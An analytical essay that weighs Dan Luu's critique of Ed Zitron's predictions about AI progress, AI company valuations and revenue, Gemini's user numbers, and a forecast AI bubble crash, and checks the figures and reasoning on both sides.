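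In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Agents still fail most of the projects, so a client couldn't hand over work without checking the result. But completing two in five is significantly more than Zitron thought the technology could do.

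The other evidence comes from mathematics. In autumn 2024 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that o1 worked on a problem for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to work for hours, days or even weeks. He asked what people would pay for a cancer drug, better batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. New Electronics' *A Bitter Lesson* counted these among OpenAI's "grandiose promises". It also warned that long chains of reasoning are expensive because the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of their length.

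About two years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported the result that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

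Zitron says AI can't be relied on because it only produces probable text. But Lean would have rejected any false steps Claude produced, so the result is correct even though the model can hallucinate.

Luu published his essay more than two months before the proof, so his verdict doesn't depend on it. One of his own examples was text-search software with its own compiler. He says it took minutes of human time and estimates that hiring experts to write it would once have cost at least a million dollars.

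### "Basically the same as they were a year ago"

The two remarks that Luu combines, "trapped in amber" from December 2024 and "basically the same" from January 2026, are not equally bad.

The first statement looks better in context. Zitron was complaining that there were no "industry-defining products", and he cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that more powerful models don't unlock new features. Someone could believe both and still accept that the models had improved. Luu quotes the sentence on its own, which makes it sound more like a claim about models than it was. But he hasn't misjudged the article as a whole, because Zitron also wrote there that the technology "doesn't do much more than it did a few months ago".

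That excuse doesn't apply to Zitron's January 2026 remark, because he was talking about the models and added that they had "the same efficacy". In the year he was describing, coding agents that run and test their own work came into wide use, and OpenAI released Sora 2.

Later remarks extend Luu's chain to August 2026. Luu raises an objection to chaining: people who say that something hasn't changed in a year may mean that it has changed very little, and small changes add up over many years. He gives the example of a 1% change each year, and replies that the chain covers only about three years.

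His reply is sound, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer. If someone calls any yearly change smaller than x "no change", then n years of no change allow a total change of up to

(1 + x)ⁿ − 1

If people call AI "the same" when it changes by up to 10% a year, it could change by 33% over three years. Doubling in three years would take about 26% a year, which few people would call "the same". These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the ability of AI as a single quantity. They show that loose speech can hide a modest improvement over three years but not a very large one.

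Another weakness of chaining the claims is that it assumes Zitron held one steady view, when he often contradicts himself. The chain may therefore be better evidence that he is inconsistent than that he believed nothing had changed since 2023. Luu doesn't really need the chain, since the January 2026 claim is false regardless of the others.

### "He never said that"

Zitron said in 2024 and 2025 that language models couldn't improve further for fundamental reasons. Luu found that when people mention this on forums, Zitron's defenders often reply that he never said it.

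Zitron's style gives them some support. The best-known passage of his March 2024 article is a string of questions beginning with "What if", and he put it at the top of his December article. He often writes "I hypothesize" or "I believe". In an interview that Luu describes, the interviewer says that models have improved a lot over the past year, and Zitron answers, "have they?" Luu admits that one could technically call this a question and not a claim. But Zitron stated as fact in July 2024 that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", and in December that models weren't going to get better.

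Another defence is that Zitron did make the prediction and was right, because progress has been only linear. In simianwords's Hacker News thread, the user abroszka33 wrote that every AI benchmark improves linearly. simianwords replied with a link to METR's work on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and abroszka33 conceded that "some weird benchmarks" had an exponential trend. Luu doesn't trust METR's measure either.

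The defence fails even without METR. Linear progress is no evidence of an upper limit, because a straight line keeps going up. The Remote Labor Index rose by nearly 39 percentage points in 13 months, or about 3 points a month. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether progress between them was linear, but if it was and stayed that way, agents would reach 100% in less than two years. In July 2024, immediately after the sentence containing "linear", Zitron also wrote that he saw no signs the technology could do significantly more.

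Some readers told Luu that Zitron wasn't wrong, just early. A prediction that a company will fail can be early, because the company might still fail later. But the claim that AI had peaked by March 2024 is false once a later model is clearly better, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. A friend of Luu's joked that these readers must expect everyone to realize eventually that the models of 2026 are no better than those of 2024.

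Other readers told Luu that too. They are now defending a position that Zitron gave up in mid-2026, when he admitted to limited improvement.

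## Predictions about AI companies, products and a crash

Zitron's financial predictions, about the revenue, users, price or survival of companies, are easier to check than claims about whether a model has improved, which take some judgement to assess. Several came with a figure or a date. Apart from his claim that Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying, the clearest concern the price of Cursor, the number of people using Google's Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's revenue and the date of a crash. Zitron was wrong about Cursor, Gemini and the crash. The OpenAI forecast that he ridiculed runs until 2029, and the company is ahead of it so far.

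### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, made by Anysphere. Zitron expected it to sell at a fire-sale price. His $10 billion threshold was close to the $9.9 billion at which investors valued the company in mid-2025, so he was in effect predicting that nobody would pay that valuation. Around then, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, Zitron granted that software developers generally like Cursor, then added that perhaps he should have said "liked".

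He thought the same of AI startups in general. In his August 2025 podcast episode *The AI Money Trap, Part One*, he argued that their valuations made them "impossible targets for acquisition or IPO" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). His doubts about Cursor persuaded some careful readers. In *Cursor's Conundrum*, the writer of MBI Deep Dives describes starting to wonder about the company's long-term future after reading only half of Zitron's *AI Is A Money Trap*.

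In November 2025 Cursor raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Evans (2025) thought it more significant that the company had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue: "Valuations may be frothy, but people are buying products."

The buyer was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had acquired his AI lab xAI in February 2026. In April SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to "work together" with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). That fee was as high as the price Zitron had thought implausible for the whole company. SpaceX signed a binding $60 billion deal on 16 June, according to Dina's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (2026). The merger took effect on 14 August, according to Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at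 $60 billion implied value* (2026). Luu published his essay about two weeks later.

SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, which had a market price because the company had just gone public. Someone who thinks AI companies are overpriced could object that SpaceX used inflated stock to buy another inflated company, and so didn't really pay $60 billion. But the shares would have to lose five-sixths of their value before the payment was worth only $10 billion. Cursor also had another offer. Ding says in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that Cursor was closing an oversubscribed funding round at $50 billion in the same week that its founders agreed to sell.

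SpaceX may well have overpaid. The research firm PitchBook (2026) called the deal an admission that xAI was behind and complained that xAI kept absorbing enormous sums with no clear path to matching the leading labs. But PitchBook was criticizing the buyer, whereas Zitron predicted that there wouldn't be a realistic buyer.

He has a better case for "dying". Tech Jack Solutions (2026) cites spending by customers of the payment-card company Ramp. Cursor's share of their spending on AI coding tools fell from about 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, while Claude Code, a rival product from Anthropic, reached about 50%. Cursor's heavy reliance on Anthropic's models is a real weakness, because its supplier was also taking its customers.

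Still, a company can lose market share while its revenue grows. With those percentages, Cursor's revenue from Ramp's customers would have fallen only if their total spending on such tools grew by less than 58% (41 ÷ 26 ≈ 1.58) in a year when coding agents came into wide use. Cursor later sold for six times the price Zitron had ruled out, even though it had been losing share to a stronger rival.

### Gemini's 500 million users

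In December 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that he wanted Gemini to reach 500 million monthly users. Android Authority reported the goal. TipRanks' *Google's Pichai wants Gemini chatbot to be used by 500M people*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal, gives the deadline as the end of 2025. Zitron called the goal "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said he meant Pichai.

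The target understandably looked wild to Zitron. In *The Generative AI Con*, published in February 2025, he compared it with an estimate from the web-traffic firm Similarweb that Gemini's website had 47.3 million visitors in January. Google would have needed more than ten times that number within a year. But the estimate covered only the website, and many people use Gemini through a phone app.

By late April Zitron himself was citing 350 million monthly users for Gemini. He argued in *Reality Check* that readers were "being swindled", because in March Google had begun replacing Google Assistant, the older voice helper on its phones, with Gemini.

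Willison quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, as reporting more than 650 million monthly Gemini users with its results for the third quarter of 2025, so Google passed the target before the deadline. Alphabet reported 750 million in February 2026, the number Luu uses for the end of 2025, and 900 million in May, according to Mentat's *Gemini's 900 million*. Webull reported that Pichai has since announced more than a billion.

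These are monthly active users, the number of different people who use a product at least once in a month. The measure is generous, since a person who opens the app once by accident may count as much as one who uses it all day. It also makes Gemini look more popular relative to ChatGPT, because OpenAI counts weekly users. Willison presumes that "Gemini app" covers the phone apps and the website, which would leave out people who only see an AI summary above their Google search results.

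Zitron's complaint about Google Assistant is therefore the one that could matter. If someone asks their phone for a timer and Gemini now answers instead of Google Assistant, Google may have gained a user who never chose Gemini. Outsiders can't tell how many such people there are. Without them, Google would have missed its target only if they made up more than a third of the 750 million.

Even then, the prediction would still be wrong, because Google set the goal itself and measured it in its usual way, and Zitron said it was absurd for the company to expect to reach it. Google exceeded the goal by half. Zitron might have been right if he had made the narrower claim that Google would reach 500 million largely by moving people over from an older product.

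### OpenAI's revenue forecast

In October 2024, Zitron likened OpenAI's forecast of $11.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029 to a financial crime. He attacked a later version even more fiercely in *Reality Check*, which is largely a response to The Information's April 2025 report that OpenAI now expected $125 billion in 2029. He called the projections "ridiculous, obscene and fantastical" and said there was reason to worry about whether OpenAI would reach even its 2025 target, which he said would take $3 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and "an act of God".

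He wasn't the only one who found the numbers hard to believe. Battelle Media's *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years* (2025) asked much the same thing. But OpenAI hit the target for 2025, and it has raised its long-range forecasts since:

| Year | Forecast in autumn 2024 | Forecast in April 2025 | Later forecast (2026) | Actual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13 billion | | $13.07 billion |
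| 2026 | | $29 billion | | $5.7 billion in the first quarter |
| 2027 | | $54 billion | | |
| 2028 | | $86 billion | | |
| 2029 | $100 billion | $125 billion | | |
| 2030 | | $174 billion | $284 billion | |

The figure for 2030 in the April 2025 forecast comes from Slashdot's *OpenAI Forecasts Revenue Topping $125 Billion in 2029* (2025), and the later one from The Information.

Zitron was slow to accept OpenAI's 2025 revenue. In August 2025, in *AI Bubble 2027*, he estimated that the company had made about $5.26 billion so far that year. By 2026 he was saying it had made "a mere $2.27 billion" in the first half of 2025 and that every other outlet massively inflated its sales. The Pixel Envy post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* notes that in April 2026 he still considered $13 billion very unlikely. He then obtained and published OpenAI's accounts, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion and an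 operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. He deserves credit for publishing figures that proved him wrong.

The right figure to compare with the forecasts is probably $13.07 billion, OpenAI's 2025 revenue before it gives Microsoft a 20% share. Zitron has argued that OpenAI made little more than $10 billion after that share, which would fall short of both forecasts. But he also quotes The Information as saying that OpenAI's financial statements count sales before Microsoft takes its share, and one would expect the forecasts to do the same.

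Zitron has a stronger case when he warns about run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI takes its revenue for four weeks and multiplies it by 13. For a fast-growing company, the result is well above its revenue for the past twelve months, and journalists sometimes confuse the two.

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), in a note added this June, puts OpenAI's run rate at roughly $25 billion, or about $6.25 billion a quarter. To earn $29 billion in 2026 after a first quarter of $5.7 billion, the company would have to average almost $7.8 billion in each of the other three. It could do that if it kept growing quickly, but that isn't certain. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal. The investor Gene Munster, whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the report left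 it unclear whether the company had missed its internal projections or a more ambitious target.

Luu says that OpenAI has achieved its forecast "so far", but the forecast of $100 billion for 2029 can't be checked yet. That figure is probably why Zitron used the word "crime". To reach it, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow from $13.07 billion in 2025 by about 66% a year for four years. That is slightly slower than the 71% a year implied by the original forecast, because 2025 went better than planned, but few companies of that size have grown so fast. The Information, which published several of these projections, itself asks how anyone can take revenue forecasts for 2030 seriously. Zitron was wrong to doubt the 2025 forecast, but he may still be right about 2029, so this is a weaker miss than his predictions about Cursor or Gemini.

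He made a similar mistake about Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In *The Generative AI Con* he called it "laughable" that Anthropic might make $34.5 billion in 2027. That was an optimistic case, and the company thought $12 billion was most likely. In 2026 simianwords put Anthropic's revenue at $40 billion a year. If that is a run rate, it doesn't settle a forecast for 2027, but Anthropic's sales would now have to shrink for $34.5 billion to be too high.

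### A crash by the middle of 2026

Whether the bubble had popped by the end of the second quarter of 2026 depends on what popping means. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron described it as a series of events in which big technology companies pull away from AI, investment dries up, and AI companies wither because they "can't raise more money, can't go public, and can't sell to anybody".

None of this had happened by the deadline. OpenAI announced its $122 billion funding round on 31 March. SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion, and a few days later it agreed to buy Cursor. CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) calls the IPO the largest in history. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June, although Zitron had written that going public would be "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI and Anthropic.

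The SpaceX offering is imperfect evidence, because many investors presumably bought shares for the rocket and satellite businesses, and PitchBook regarded the AI business as a distraction from an otherwise exciting story. Cursor's sale and OpenAI's funding round do not have this problem.

Big technology companies hadn't pulled away either. In April 2025 Zitron thought they were starting to. He wrote "It's happening," citing analysts at Wells Fargo and TD Cowen who had found that Amazon and Microsoft were pausing or slowing their leasing of data centers. Wells Fargo had added that such pauses typically last 6 to 12 months. Zitron's own totals suggest that this one had little effect on spending. In February 2025 he put the largest cloud companies' capital spending on generative AI at over $200 billion, and by August 2026 he was counting more than a trillion dollars of capital investment in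 AI. The two totals may not cover quite the same spending, but the difference is far too large for the companies to have pulled away.

Zitron had answered the question of when the bubble would pop with a definite "no later than" deadline, and money was still pouring in when that deadline passed. Because he expected the bursting to take "upwards of a year", a defender could argue that it might have begun unnoticed in the spring of 2026. The Argument reported that he wrote in April that things were "beginning to unwind", but he had also seen signs of bursting a year earlier.

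### From dates to conditions

Zitron said it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" in the same place that he gave the Q2 2026 deadline. Midway through that remark he added in parentheses "though I stand by my prediction", which Luu quotes in a footnote. So he was keeping the date while telling readers to pay more attention to something else.

Luu wonders whether repeated failure drove Zitron away from dates. It could have, but the Q2 2026 prediction can't have been the cause, since it hadn't failed yet. Zitron had also been writing about conditions since at least 2024, when *Burst Damage* listed "pale horses", or warning signs of a coming collapse. *AI Bubble 2027* followed a year later. He still used dates in January 2026, when he presented 2026 as the bubble's year of reckoning in his podcast episode *Monologue*. Luu may well be right that dated predictions became rarer, though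 he gives no count.

There is a good argument for the change. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an AI bubble is highly probable but that nobody can predict when one will pop. A commenter replying to simianwords said the same. Alan Greenspan's phrase "irrational exuberance", which Zitron mentions, illustrates the difficulty. Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, used it about the stock market in December 1996, and technology stocks kept rising until March 2000. Anyone who took it as a signal to sell would have been right about the bubble but more than three years early.

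*AI Bubble 2027* includes two conditions that are easy to test. Either OpenAI or Anthropic has to die, and Meta, Google, Amazon or Microsoft has to end its heavy spending and admit that it has built enough. The condition about Nvidia is much harder to test. Zitron says that Nvidia's growth will inevitably slow and that the AI story will crumble when it does, but he also says that the bubble might reinflate a bit if Nvidia reports good results, or that the market might not care.

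In August 2025 Zitron wrote that many of his "pale horses", or warning signs of a collapse, had already come true, including price increases and usage limits at OpenAI and Anthropic. No crash followed within the next ten months, so they weren't very good signs. A company may raise prices or ration its product because it is running out of money, but it may also do so because it has more customers than it can serve.

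Zitron is also harder on other people's hedging than on his own. In *AI Bubble 2027* he mocks *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, for using invented company names and says its authors "can't even commit to a prediction". In the next paragraph he says that he won't write a strict timeline.

He didn't have to choose between an exact date and no date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a bubble has a 3% chance of bursting in any given month. The chance that it bursts within n months is

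1 − 0.97ⁿ

which is about 31% after one year, 52% after two and 67% after three. (The 3% is only an example.) Such a forecast admits that nobody can time a crash, and it can still count against the forecaster, because three quiet years would be mildly embarrassing and ten would be very embarrassing. With Zitron's own definition of a burst attached, it would have been a real improvement on "No later than Q2 2026".

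Defining a burst was a reasonable correction, but Zitron didn't need to drop time limits to do it.

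## Testing the reasoning behind a prediction

Someone who expected the stock market to fall in early 2020 because shares were too expensive would have been right, but only because a pandemic arrived. Luu similarly points out that a forecaster with exactly Zitron's record could have had reasonable reasons that didn't work out, while another could be right every time for reasons that were all wrong. The reasoning matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a forecaster's next prediction, because that prediction will probably come from the same kind of reasoning.

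Luu works through one of Zitron's arguments in detail and says that it illustrates the rest. It comes from the November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Facebook a dying product and Meta more or less a dying company. He also said that the big technology companies, naming Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. The argument has four links:

1. People are using Facebook less.
2. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google search from 2020 to 2024, badly damaged it.
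3. The companies have run out of ways to grow.
4. They are therefore desperate, and are pushing AI into everything to get growth going again.

Luu answers mainly by citing the companies' results. The table gives his calendar-year figures for revenue and then operating profit, which is what remains after running costs but before interest and tax.

| Period | Meta | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
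| 2023 | $135B / $47B | $307B / $84B | $228B / $101B |
| 2024 | $165B / $69B | $350B / $112B | $262B / $118B |
| 2025 | $201B / $83B | $403B / $129B | $305B / $143B |
| First half of 2026 | $117B / $42B | $230B / $80B | $173B / $79B |

The 2026 figures for Meta match the company's own report of $117.1 billion in revenue and $41.6 billion in operating profit for the half-year (Meta, 2026). None of the three companies looks like it's dying. But a company can have good results for years after something has gone wrong, so each link in the reasoning still needs checking.

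### Facebook's users

Luu says that Zitron seems to have based his claim that Facebook's use fell on Similarweb's estimates, and ignored Meta's own user counts, revenue and profit. In Luu's experience, such outside estimates are good for little more than a rough order of magnitude. After publication, Luu revised his sentence about Meta's own count to say that Meta's numbers show "no such sustained decline".

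That may be fair to the talk, but Zitron had looked at Meta's numbers. *We're Watching Facebook Die*, from May 2024, opens with the company's latest revenue and profit. It also reports that Facebook had 3.07 billion monthly users at the end of 2023, up from 2.99 billion in the first quarter. Zitron discounted the numbers because he suspected that Meta had something to hide. It had just stopped publishing Facebook's user count in favor of "family daily active people", the number of people who use at least one of its apps on a given day.

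The suspicion was reasonable, but Zitron misread the figures. He was puzzled that Meta had 2.11 billion daily users by one measure and 3.19 billion by the other. The smaller number was for Facebook alone and the larger one was for all of Meta's apps. He made the same mistake with Threads, Meta's newer app, which had reached 130 million monthly users. What he called Meta's overall total had risen by only about 20 million in a quarter, so he concluded that Meta was losing tens of millions of users elsewhere. But that figure was also for Facebook alone, so new Threads users wouldn't have raised it.

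The Similarweb data had a different problem, because it didn't count people who switched from Facebook's website to the phone app. It showed visitors to the website falling 27%, from 1.456 billion in May 2021 to 1.059 billion in April 2024. In *The Rot-Com Bubble*, Zitron acknowledged that similar traffic figures left out apps, but thought this was unlikely to matter much for many of the sites. It surely matters for Facebook, where his own figure for monthly app users fell 2.2% in a year, which might be worrying but is hardly a collapse.

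The number of people using at least one of Meta's apps each day had risen to 3.60 billion by June 2026. WhatsApp or Instagram could account for the whole rise, so it doesn't prove that Facebook itself is growing. Zitron may yet be right about Facebook, but the rise counts against his prediction as applied to Meta as a whole.

### Raghavan and Google search

Zitron based his case against Raghavan on emails from the US Justice Department's antitrust trial against Google. He summarized it in *Requiem for Raghavan* a few weeks before the talk. In 2019, Google's ads and finance teams feared a disappointing quarter and declared an internal emergency. Raghavan, then head of ads, pressed Ben Gomes, the head of search, to increase the number of searches, and took over search the next year. Zitron guessed that Google had let spam back into the results to increase searches. Google denies this.

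Luu agrees that Google search has serious problems, but he doesn't think Zitron has shown that Raghavan caused them. Google search engineers who commented on the story didn't seem to think so either. When Luu was at Google in 2013, he asked a search engineer about plans to make ads look more like search results. The engineer said Google would do it over several years, in steps too small for anyone to fight, because every step made a lot more money. Luu says this happened, and would have happened with or without Raghavan.

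The story also undermines Zitron's conclusion that Google was already desperate in 2024. Zitron himself says that Raghavan deliberately made search worse to sell more ads, and that Google's revenue grew remarkably. Luu allows that users might eventually leave, but Zitron's claim was about 2024. Google also has YouTube and its cloud business, which could grow even if search didn't.

In his written version, Zitron answers that the trick wore off, which Luu doesn't address. Google's growth peaked at over 60% in 2021 and fell to 0.96% in the last quarter of 2022, and the company's aggressive push into AI followed. This argument is better than the one in the talk because the bad quarter comes before the supposed panic. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in that same quarter, which would have given Google a reason to hurry even if sales had been excellent.

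Growth had also recovered by the time Zitron gave his talk. In October 2024, he wrote that it showed no signs of returning to the days when 17% counted as a bad quarter. By Luu's figures, growth was 14% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, so Zitron was right for a while, but it rose to 23% in the first half of 2026.

### From no growth to desperation

Zitron argues the third link most fully in *The Rot-Com Bubble*. Technology companies had relied on a series of huge new markets, such as smartphones, social media and cloud computing, and he thought they might have none left. Only 100 million people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. The remaining needs might not bring the companies "perpetual double-digit revenue growth".

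The three companies have had double-digit growth ever since. Their slowest rate from 2024 onward is Alphabet's 14%. Mark Zuckerberg says that AI is accelerating Meta's core business, which could support the defence that the companies were desperate and AI rescued them. But Zitron's supporters can't easily use this defence, because it would mean giving up his other main claim, that generative AI has little use.

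The last link in Zitron's argument is circular. In the talk, he says the companies push AI because they are desperate. In *The Rot-Com Bubble*, he offers their shared enthusiasm for AI as "proof that things are getting desperate". Without the circular reasoning, his argument is only that large, growing companies are spending heavily on something he doesn't think will be profitable.

Luu says that every significant part of this reasoning is wrong, and implausible to anyone who knows Google or other big companies. That is a bit too strong on Raghavan, because the emails are real evidence that the ads side of Google pressured the search team. But even if Zitron were completely right about Raghavan, he would have shown that Google was greedy rather than desperate.

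### Meta's shrinking margin

Luu's figures show that Meta's profit has been growing much more slowly than its revenue, but he doesn't discuss this. Operating profit was about 42% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about 36% a year later.

Nearly half of that fall comes from $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance pay, both in the second quarter. Without them the margin would have been about 39%. The main reason for the rest is research and development, whose cost rose by 57% while revenue rose by 30%. Losses at Meta's virtual reality division hardly changed, so most of the extra spending probably went to AI. After the second-quarter results, analysts slightly raised their revenue forecasts for Meta and lowered their profit forecasts because of AI spending, according to S&P Global (2026).

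This spending also lowers operating profit gradually, because a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use the equipment. Meta bought $49.1 billion of property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but subtracted $12.4 billion from its profit for depreciation and amortization, the share of such costs charged to that period. Free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, fell from $18.9 billion to $13.2 billion.

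It turned negative in the third quarter, after Luu had published, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Operating profit fell that quarter because Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen by about 11%.

There is good evidence that AI is making Meta less profitable, at least for now. Zitron's older complaint that Zuckerberg had failed to grow the business outside advertising has also held up. Advertising brought in about 97% of revenue when he wrote that on Where's Your Ed At, and it now brings in about 98%.

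Neither of these amounts to dying, though Zitron isn't alone in using the word. In May 2026 The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Tech Policy Briefing Conference Call on Meta, AI Spending* (2026) recorded a discussion with the journalist Julia Angwin about her New York Times essay, "Meta Is Dying. It's About Time". If Meta does get into serious trouble because people abandon Facebook, that would vindicate what Zitron said in 2024. If it instead ruins itself by building data centers while its apps keep growing, he'll have been right about the company for the wrong reason.

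### Google and the 500 million users

In the talk, Zitron described Google as so desperate that it would put AI into everything. He later said that Pichai should have been fired for expecting 500 million people to use Gemini. Dennis Snell pointed out to Luu that these claims are inconsistent. If Google is willing to put AI in front of everyone who uses its products, it can raise Gemini's user numbers almost as high as it likes.

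Both claims could technically be true. Zitron had complained about Google forcing AI into its search results, and people who see an AI summary there probably don't count as users of the Gemini app. But Google clearly could also move people to the app. By April 2025, Zitron was complaining that Google was replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, which is roughly what Snell says Zitron's first claim should have led him to expect.

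Luu also says that both claims are wrong because Gemini had 750 million users, and a desperate Google could easily have got past a billion. This is a poor test, because Gemini has since passed a billion users, and that doesn't show that Google is now desperate.

### Adding up Anthropic's revenue

People cite Zitron for his numbers, so mistakes in his arithmetic matter more than a bad theory about Google's managers. In March 2026, in *The Beginning Of History*, he tried to work out how much revenue Anthropic had taken in. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, had described revenue to date as "exceeding $5 billion" in a statement to a court. But the press had reported $4.5 billion for 2025 alone, and in February the company had announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion. Zitron didn't believe all three figures could be true.

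Zitron converted Anthropic's run rates into monthly revenue and added up the months. The published run rates from January 2025 onward gave him $4.837 billion, with four gaps. He filled the gaps with deliberately low estimates and reached $6.66 billion, far above $5 billion. For 2025 alone he got $3.642 billion, and he wrote that there wasn't "a chance in Hell" that Anthropic had made $4.5 billion.

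The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, checked the spreadsheet. Luu reports that Lee found Zitron had skipped some days, counted others twice and treated two months as one.

Some errors are visible in the article itself. The four estimates and the $4.837 billion add up to about $6.05 billion, not $6.66 billion. Zitron also seems to have swapped two estimates. He gives $271 million for 20 days of August 2025 at a run rate of $4 billion, and $219.1 million for 11 days of January 2026 at a run rate of $9 billion. The sums come out the other way round:

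$4,000 million × 20/365 ≈ $219 million

$9,000 million × 11/365 ≈ $271 million

The swap doesn't affect the total, but the low estimates weaken Zitron's argument. They were a fair choice for the comparison with Rao's $5 billion because they made it harder for him to find an excess. For 2025, though, he wanted to show that revenue was too small, and low estimates made that easier. He may even have left his estimates out of the 2025 total. He says he got $3.642 billion by removing "the estimates and annualized revenues for 2026", which could mean all the estimates or only those for 2026. If he removed them all, adding back his own estimates for April, August and November 2025 gives about $4.6 billion, slightly more than the amount he had ruled out.

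Rao's statement is still odd. A total of $6 billion does exceed $5 billion, but a finance chief would normally want to give the bigger number. Zitron expected people to point to the word "exceeding", and replied that by that reasoning he could say whatever number he wanted. Zitron was right to question the statement, but it's weak evidence against the $4.5 billion figure, which is close to the $4.7 billion that Anthropic had expected for 2025, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble*.

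Zitron doesn't seem to have changed his mind. simianwords says Zitron refused to fix the calculation. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in Where's Your Ed At in May, he still found the company's revenue "tough to reconcile with previous reporting".

Others took his side. flyingpenguin's blog post *Where's Ed* repeated the comparison and called the math too simple to deny. On Hacker News, the user disgruntledphd2 objected that run-rate revenue has no official accounting definition, so companies can calculate it however they like. That is a fair complaint, and Muppidi, in *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth*, reports that the AI companies' figures have attracted wider scrutiny. But the lack of a definition doesn't excuse counting the same days twice, and if nobody knows how Anthropic calculates its run rate, Zitron can't use it to work out the company's revenue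 to the nearest million.

### Piper on the changing argument

Kelsey Piper's April 2026 article in The Argument describes how Zitron's reasons have changed while his conclusion has stayed the same. In 2024 he quoted companies that said AI had added nothing to their revenue. By 2026 many businesses were paying for AI, and the price of GPT-4-level output had fallen to about a thousandth of its earlier level. So he relied increasingly on suggestions of fraud. He compared OpenAI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and wrote that he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI was counting free usage as sales.

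It's fine to change an argument when the facts change. But when the main reason for a belief fails, the belief should weaken until an equally good reason replaces it, and a hunch about fraud isn't as good. Zitron later weakened that hunch himself by publishing OpenAI's accounts, which showed 2025 revenue close to the figure he had refused to believe.

Piper also finds that some of Zitron's arguments conflict. Zitron says AI isn't a real business because companies don't do much with it, and also because some subscribers use far more than they pay for. Piper compares the heavy users to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which can lose money on them and still make a profit overall.

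Zitron also says both that the industry is building far too many data centers and that many of them aren't getting built. If many aren't getting built, overbuilding is less dangerous. Zitron could partly answer this objection, because a delay can ruin whoever borrowed the money to build, even if it saves an AI company from paying for computers it doesn't need. But then he'd have to work out who loses in each case. Piper complains that he just counts both claims against AI.

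She thinks his suspicion also keeps him from making better arguments. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI made money running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of training it before a newer model replaced it. A critic could build a serious case on that estimate, since competition may force the companies to keep replacing models before recovering their training costs. Zitron can't make that case because he has rejected the figures it relies on.

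In *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, Heer calls this reasoning "much closer to conspiracy thinking". According to Piper, once Zitron has dismissed the revenue as fake, he can also dismiss any plans based on it, and then treat people who believe the numbers as complicit.

### Zitron as a reporter

The best defence of Zitron's financial work is that he uncovers new information. In Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, he reported what the two companies were paying for Amazon's cloud computing. He says he also confirmed, about two weeks before Bloomberg reported it, that OpenAI had dropped out of expanding its Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Oracle, which is involved in the project, disputes the report. Zitron also broke the story of the OpenAI accounts.

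Luu complains that the numbers in Zitron's posts don't connect to a coherent argument. That describes the Anthropic spreadsheet well, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the figures Zitron got from his sources. Zitron reports that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion with Amazon in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, the bill for the year would be about $3.5 billion, or three-quarters of the $4.7 billion in revenue the company expected. Even someone who believes every revenue figure Anthropic has published would have good reason to ask how it was going to make money.

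## Weighing how sure the forecaster was

Luu objects to Zitron's confidence as well as his errors. Wrongly calling a company's target absurd is a worse mistake than wrongly saying the company will probably miss it, because the writer is telling readers they can ignore the chance that the company will succeed. To measure how much worse, a reviewer has to know how sure the writer was, and none of the predictions discussed so far came with a percentage.

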